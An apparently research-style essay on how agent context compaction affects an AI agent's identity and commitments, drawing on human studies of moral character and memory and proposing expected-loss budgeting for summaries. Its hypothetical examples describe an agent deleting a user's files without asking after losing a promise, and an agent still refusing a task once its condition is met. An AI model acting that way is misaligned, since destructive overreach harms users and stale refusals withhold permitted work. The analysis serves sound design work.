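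The standard files already encourage such talk. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes the words "You're becoming someone", and its identity file invites the agent to work out who it is. Lewis thinks these files explain the reflective tone better than the models' training does. The philosophical ideas come from human writing. The Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced, appears in 858 of the posts and comments, or about one in 2,500.

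The remarks are also inconsistent. On the day Ronin called summaries funerals, it posted a manifesto for a builders' group that banned metaphysics and cared only whether members could compress their context efficiently. An agent that reads a summary also cannot judge the loss well, because it no longer has the original to compare. Strohminger saw the same problem in asking people with amnesia how much they had changed.

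The posts are better evidence about what the agents could read. In a post about summaries, Ronin correctly distinguishes between memory in the context, in a file that an agent can choose to open, and in a linked database. Lewis argues that agents' accurate remarks about Moltbook must have come from their context, because developers had fixed the models' weights before the site existed. Text in the context can also affect what an agent does later. Lewis found that eudaemon_0 adopted terms from another agent and kept using them across sessions, so the terms must have survived in its files or in posts it could reread. If an agent writes in its notes that every summary is a funeral, it may repeat the idea in later sessions simply because it read it there.

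### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the separate and combined effects of moral change and memory loss in an AI agent. Ru lists a similar design as future work, in which researchers would change an agent's behaviour, its shared history, or both.

Such an experiment could recruit people who have worked with the same agent for several weeks and randomly divide them into four groups. The first group's agent would stay as it was. The second group's would lose the record of their work together, the third's would start to hide its mistakes, and the fourth's would do both. Participants would then say how similar the agent seemed, whether they thought it was the same agent or a replacement, and whether they would trust it with the same work. Asking these questions separately would avoid the ambiguity of "the same". The experiment would also be worth repeating with companion users,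 who may care about different things.

Researchers would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one in Schwenkler and colleagues' rerun of the transplant story (0.29 standard deviations). The experiments on imagined updates averaged between 80 and 100 people per group.

The hardest part would be separating a change in memory from a change in moral character, because a user who doesn't know that the agent has lost the record of a promise could mistake a broken promise for dishonesty. The researchers would therefore need to test two kinds of memory loss, one that removes only records of past events and one that also removes promises and rules. They would also have to record what the agent did as well as what people thought of it.

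## Applying the human findings to a compaction budget

The experiments on Jim seem to suggest a simple policy for compaction. A developer might argue for it like this:

1. When people judge whether someone is still the same person, they give moral character more weight than episodic memory.
2. Their ranking tracks the kind of continuity that is worth preserving.
3. An agent's context divides in the same way, into text that carries its character and records of events.
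4. So when a summary has to leave something out, the records of events should go first.

The argument for the policy fails, and a developer who followed it strictly could delete the record of a promise to make room for a paragraph describing the agent as reliable. The policy would still use few tokens, because a description of the agent's character takes only a few hundred, while old messages and tool results fill most of a long context. It would also often give good results, since most tool results are useless an hour later.

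### What people's ranking can tell us

The first premise is true of averages. How much more moral character matters than memory depends on which items psychologists put on their lists, and all those items described human beings. Ru cites the original experiments but warns that their ordering of traits "cannot simply be transferred to AI", and uses only the principle that some features count for more than others. The evidence supports little more than that, since nobody has compared moral change with memory loss in an AI agent.

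The claim that the ranking reflects which kinds of continuity are worth preserving is harder to defend. Strohminger and Nichols told participants that Jim otherwise behaved as before, so the score for his amnesia measures only what people think of forgetting that changes nothing else.

When an agent forgets something, its behaviour often changes too. For example, an agent might delete the wrong client folder, apologise, and promise to show its user a list before it deletes anything again. If the summary omits the promise, the agent may delete files next week without showing a list. In a comparable story, Jim would forget a promise to his wife and then break it. Readers might well think he had changed more than the amnesiac they actually read about.

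The ranking may also depend on who stands to lose. *The moral self and moral duties* suggests that losing your memories is bad for you and the people close to you, while losing your conscience could harm a much wider circle. The user of a personal agent is in the position of the family, who lose a great deal when the memories go. (An agent that sends emails or moves money can harm strangers too, of course.)

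These ratings all come from people and may not reveal what matters to the agent, if anything does. Asking the agent would not settle it either. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five conceptions of what "I" refers to: the weights, a particular instance, the whole model family, a goal, or a set of preferences. Each has its own criteria for what the model survives. A model that identifies with its weights should say that it loses nothing in compaction, because compaction doesn't change the weights. One that identifies with a goal might say that it persists only if the summary keeps the goal. If developers can train a model to give any of these answers, its answer is weak evidence about what it loses in compaction.

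### Character is mostly stored elsewhere

The weakest of the three premises is that an agent's context divides into character and episodes. Most of the agent's character is stored outside the text that a summary replaces, so ordinary compaction mainly puts the record of episodes at risk. In Jim's case, by contrast, brain damage could destroy either his conscience or his memories, so it made sense to ask which loss was worse.

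Chen's results are consistent with this. Compaction did the most damage to company policies that agents knew only from the conversation, and none to the same policies when they were in the preserved system message. All of these policies were rules about conduct, and the damage depended on whether the agent had another source for them.

The text in an agent's context also isn't sorted into skills, facts and episodes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, compares them with Soar, an older AI system whose designers kept these in separate stores. In an agent built on a language model, all three are often the same kind of text, distinguished only by a label, and one piece of text may deserve several labels.

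In an example from Natangelo, a chatbot has a note that its user has favism, an inherited condition in which some drugs can destroy red blood cells. It suggests aspirin anyway, and the user repeats that favism rules it out. The chatbot then suggests nitrofurantoin, which carries a similar warning. The user's objection is an event in the conversation, but it also states a medical fact and should act as a rule for every later suggestion. Natangelo thinks a chatbot should record such a correction as a new "operative commitment". A developer who classified it as an episode would drop it early, and the user could be harmed.

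Promises, apologies and refusals look like memories because they record what somebody said on a particular day, but they also have a moral function because they bear on what the agent should do now. Wang and colleagues define the rules in their tests by function, as those whose removal leaves the goal of the task intact but changes which actions are acceptable. Function is a better guide to what a summary must keep than whether the text looks like a memory.

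### Which episodes to drop first

A defender of the human findings could give up the contrast between character and memory and rely on the differences among memories. In the pill study, people thought that losing memories of time with one's parents changed a person far more than losing memories of commuting. A developer could rank the contents of an agent's context in the same way, keeping the conversation in which the agent and the user worked out how to divide the job and dropping repeated file listings.

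This is the best reply because it doesn't depend on where the agent's character is stored, but it gives only a rough order. The instruction "Ask before deleting" involves no shared history, so a developer who ranked items by their value to the relationship might put it near the bottom. A dull log may contain the one error message that explains a failure. The human order is most useful for choosing between episodes that won't affect what the agent does, when all that matters is which ones the user would miss.

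An agent can also save space by shortening an episode instead of dropping it. *MemPrice* (2026) treats memory management as a choice between keeping an item as it is, shortening it and deleting it. Shortening removes detail that the agent can't recover until the next refresh of its memory.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that has handled hundreds of returns and might replace the individual cases with a general rule, such as allowing express replacements for customers who received damaged items within seven days. An agent can also turn a single episode into a rule. The story of the deleted folder could become "Show the user a list before deleting anything (promised after deleting the wrong client folder)."

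A shortened episode can mislead the agent if it leaves out the reason for a decision. For example, the agent might refuse to send customer data to a contractor who has not yet signed a confidentiality agreement. If the summary is only "don't send data to the contractor", the agent may keep refusing after the contractor has signed, so the summary needs to include the condition.

Reasons can also affect how well an agent does its work. When Salle and colleagues removed an agent's earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, though Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse.

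### Estimating what each loss would cost

A developer can estimate the expected loss from dropping each item instead of ranking categories. This loss is the importance of what would change, multiplied by the chance that dropping the item changes it. Even a very important item has an expected loss of zero if the agent is sure to get the same information elsewhere.

An estimate of the chance that a note will matter has to cover the rest of the task, because compaction may remove the note for good. If a note has a 1% chance of affecting each decision and the agent has 100 decisions left, the chance that it affects at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the decisions are independent.

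In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a stored memory's value at a given moment in a task by replaying that moment with and without the memory and comparing the outcomes. They then trained a small model to predict these values. Their software adds the memory with the highest predicted value per token, recalculates, and repeats until no other useful memory fits. It labels each memory as a goal, state, constraint, episode or reference, but no label gives a memory priority.

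In 86.9% of 1,041 such comparisons across 45 simulated household tasks, the memory made no measurable difference to what the agent did. Memories were about six times as valuable when something had failed (0.176) as in other situations (0.029). How relevant a memory seemed to the current situation was almost unrelated to its value (correlation −0.011). With 500 tokens for memories, the agent completed 86.6% of tasks using this method and 65.7% when the software chose memories by matching words.

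The results support judging memories by their effects and suggest records of errors may deserve some space. But this method alone might not protect a user's rules. Guo and colleagues measure value by the reward from the simulated environment. If that reward counts only progress and doesn't penalise rule-breaking, "ask before deleting" could have a negative value, because asking slows the agent down. Their software also selects memories again at every step, so it can later use one it passed over, whereas a memory left out during compaction may be lost.

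Duplicates are another complication. If two notes contain the same fact, dropping either one alone changes nothing, so both look worthless, but dropping both loses the fact. Guo and colleagues handle this by recalculating after each choice, and any rule based on expected loss would need to do something similar.

### A summary of 2,000 tokens

In an invented example of how the two policies differ, an agent has 8,370 tokens of material and room for 2,000 in its summary. The importance scores, from 0 to 100, and the chances are only illustrative.

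| Item | Tokens | Importance | Chance that dropping it changes something | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction ("ask before deleting") | 20 | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| An error and the promise that followed | 300 | 70 | 50% | 35 |
| Technical decisions | 900 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| History with the user | 500 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Reason for a refusal | 250 | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Tool log | 6,000 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
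| Persona text | 400 | 90 | 0% | 0 |

The persona text is important, but the software reloads it, so leaving it out of the summary changes nothing. The tool log is mostly routine, and the agent can search the transcript on disk if it needs an old result.

A developer who ranks by category starts with character, so she includes the persona text and the standing instruction first. If she defines "moral" broadly, she also includes the promise and the refusal, which brings the total to 970 tokens. The technical decisions come next because they are facts about the work rather than episodes, and they bring the total to 1,870. That leaves 130 tokens, too few for the history with the user. The agent ends up with two copies of its persona and no record of how it and the user have worked together.

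A stricter developer would count the promise and the refusal as episodes, and the result would be worse. The persona text, the instruction and the technical decisions would leave her 680 tokens for three event records that need 1,050.

Ranking by expected loss gives the persona text no value, so the summary leaves it out. The log is too long to fit. The other five items together take 1,970 tokens, so the summary can include them all.

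This result hardly depends on the invented numbers, because the developer doesn't have to choose among the five. With a budget of only 1,500 tokens, she would. Dropping the history with the user would then be enough, with an expected loss of 20, compared with 30 for dropping the technical decisions. But if the chance that losing the history changes something were 70% instead of 40%, its expected loss would be 35, and she should drop the technical decisions instead.

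*Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) treats choices like this as a knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable things. A common shortcut is to take items in order of value per token, which comes close to the best choice under certain assumptions. But with 1,500 tokens and the chances in the table, the technical decisions have the lowest value per token of the five items, so they come last and don't fit. The developer then loses 30, when a different selection would have lost only 20. If the agent cuts the promise and the refusal to 30 tokens each, all five items fit in 1,480.

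The developer can't take the importance scores from the human experiments, because those ratings give an order but can't meaningfully be added. In the pill study, the scores for losing traumatic memories and for losing cherished memories of time with parents add up to 118.9%, but nobody can change by more than 100%. The expected losses in the table have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because adding them assumes that each item matters independently of the rest.

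### Character, relationship and task

How important an item is depends on what the developer wants to continue. Continuity of character means the agent keeps acting with the same honesty, care and reliability. Continuity of relationship means the agent and the user can still draw on their shared past. Continuity of task means the work goes on without losing progress. An agent can keep one of these and lose another. Natangelo similarly thinks that a chatbot's goals, opinions and role can fail independently.

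With a budget of only 1,000 tokens, each aim leads to a different summary.

| Aim | What goes in first | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of character | The promise, the reason for the refusal and the standing instruction | 570 |
| Continuity of relationship | The history with the user, the promise and the standing instruction | 820 |
| Continuity of task | The technical decisions and the standing instruction | 920 |

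The standing instruction is in every summary because it takes up almost no space, but it doesn't fit neatly under any of the three aims. An agent that has lost it has the same dispositions as before, may remember the user well, and can probably work faster. Wang and colleagues point out that the loss of a rule can go unnoticed because the task continues smoothly. But a user who sees the agent delete a folder without asking will probably think it has become careless, because observers judge an agent's character by its behavior, which depends partly on what it knows.

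Which aim should come first depends on the agent's job. A coding agent can often recover its technical decisions from the project's files, so its summary may have more room for promises and reasons than the table suggests. A companion app is of little use without its history with the user, so preserving that history may need to come first.

Ru suggests letting users choose which features of an agent to preserve, and predicts that they will accept a change more easily if they had a say in it. For compaction, a developer could let users read and edit the summary before the agent continues. Users might notice a missing rule, but they will probably stop reading the summaries if they have to check one every hour. Ru also notes that the information users most associate with a particular agent may include private conversations, which is a reason not to save everything.

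### Separate files for identity and memory

Some developers already store an agent's identity apart from its memory. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, describes soul.py, an open-source program with two text files that users can read and edit. SOUL.md contains the agent's personality, values, style and limits on its behaviour. MEMORY.md is a log of every exchange. The first version put both files into the context in full, while later versions search the log and load what seems relevant.

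Menon got the idea from Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Jimmie couldn't form new memories, and every few minutes his experience reset to 1945. But he still responded to music, took part in religious services and performed complex tasks he had learned. Strohminger and Nichols also mention him as someone whose self survived his amnesia. Menon concludes that human identity has several supports, so a person who loses one can rely on the others, and that agents should have several too.

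Menon admits the comparison is imperfect. Jimmie had continuous experience even though he could not remember it, whereas the software starts an agent afresh each time it runs. The design is therefore meant to preserve only consistent behaviour, values and knowledge.

soul.py protects the agent's character whatever happens to the record of events, which seems to put the tempting argument into practice. This is useful, but neither file is a good place for a promise. SOUL.md is for general traits, and the promise about deletions concerns one user's files. In MEMORY.md, the promise is one entry among perhaps thousands, and for most requests the current version retrieves only the five best matches. "Free up some disk space" may not match an apology about a client folder, and Guo and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on apparent relevance.

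Menon proposes further files for procedures, relationships and marking which memories are important. One sample entry, a caution flag after a failure on financial advice, would preserve the lesson of the error in a few words. Another file would list the agent's core values, style and red lines, so that software could check whether the agent had drifted from them. Menon has not yet built any of these files, or tested what happens when an agent loses one of the two that exist.

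The drift check might also miss the losses that matter most here. It would compare the agent's answers to a fixed set of questions with its earlier answers. An agent that had forgotten "ask before deleting" could still answer every question about honesty and helpfulness exactly as before.

A separate list of commitments would be a more useful addition. It would contain the user's standing instructions, the agent's own promises and the conditions attached to its refusals. Wang and colleagues have tested rule lists that already do part of this, and so has Chen. Just telling the model that writes the summary to look out for rules is less effective. In Wang and colleagues' test with ordinary chats, this kept fewer than 40% of the rules, less than half as many as the separate list did.

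To include promises, the software would have to read the agent's messages as well as the user's. It would also have to remove commitments that no longer apply. Otherwise the agent might keep asking permission after the user had told it to stop, or refuse to send data to a contractor who has since signed the agreement.
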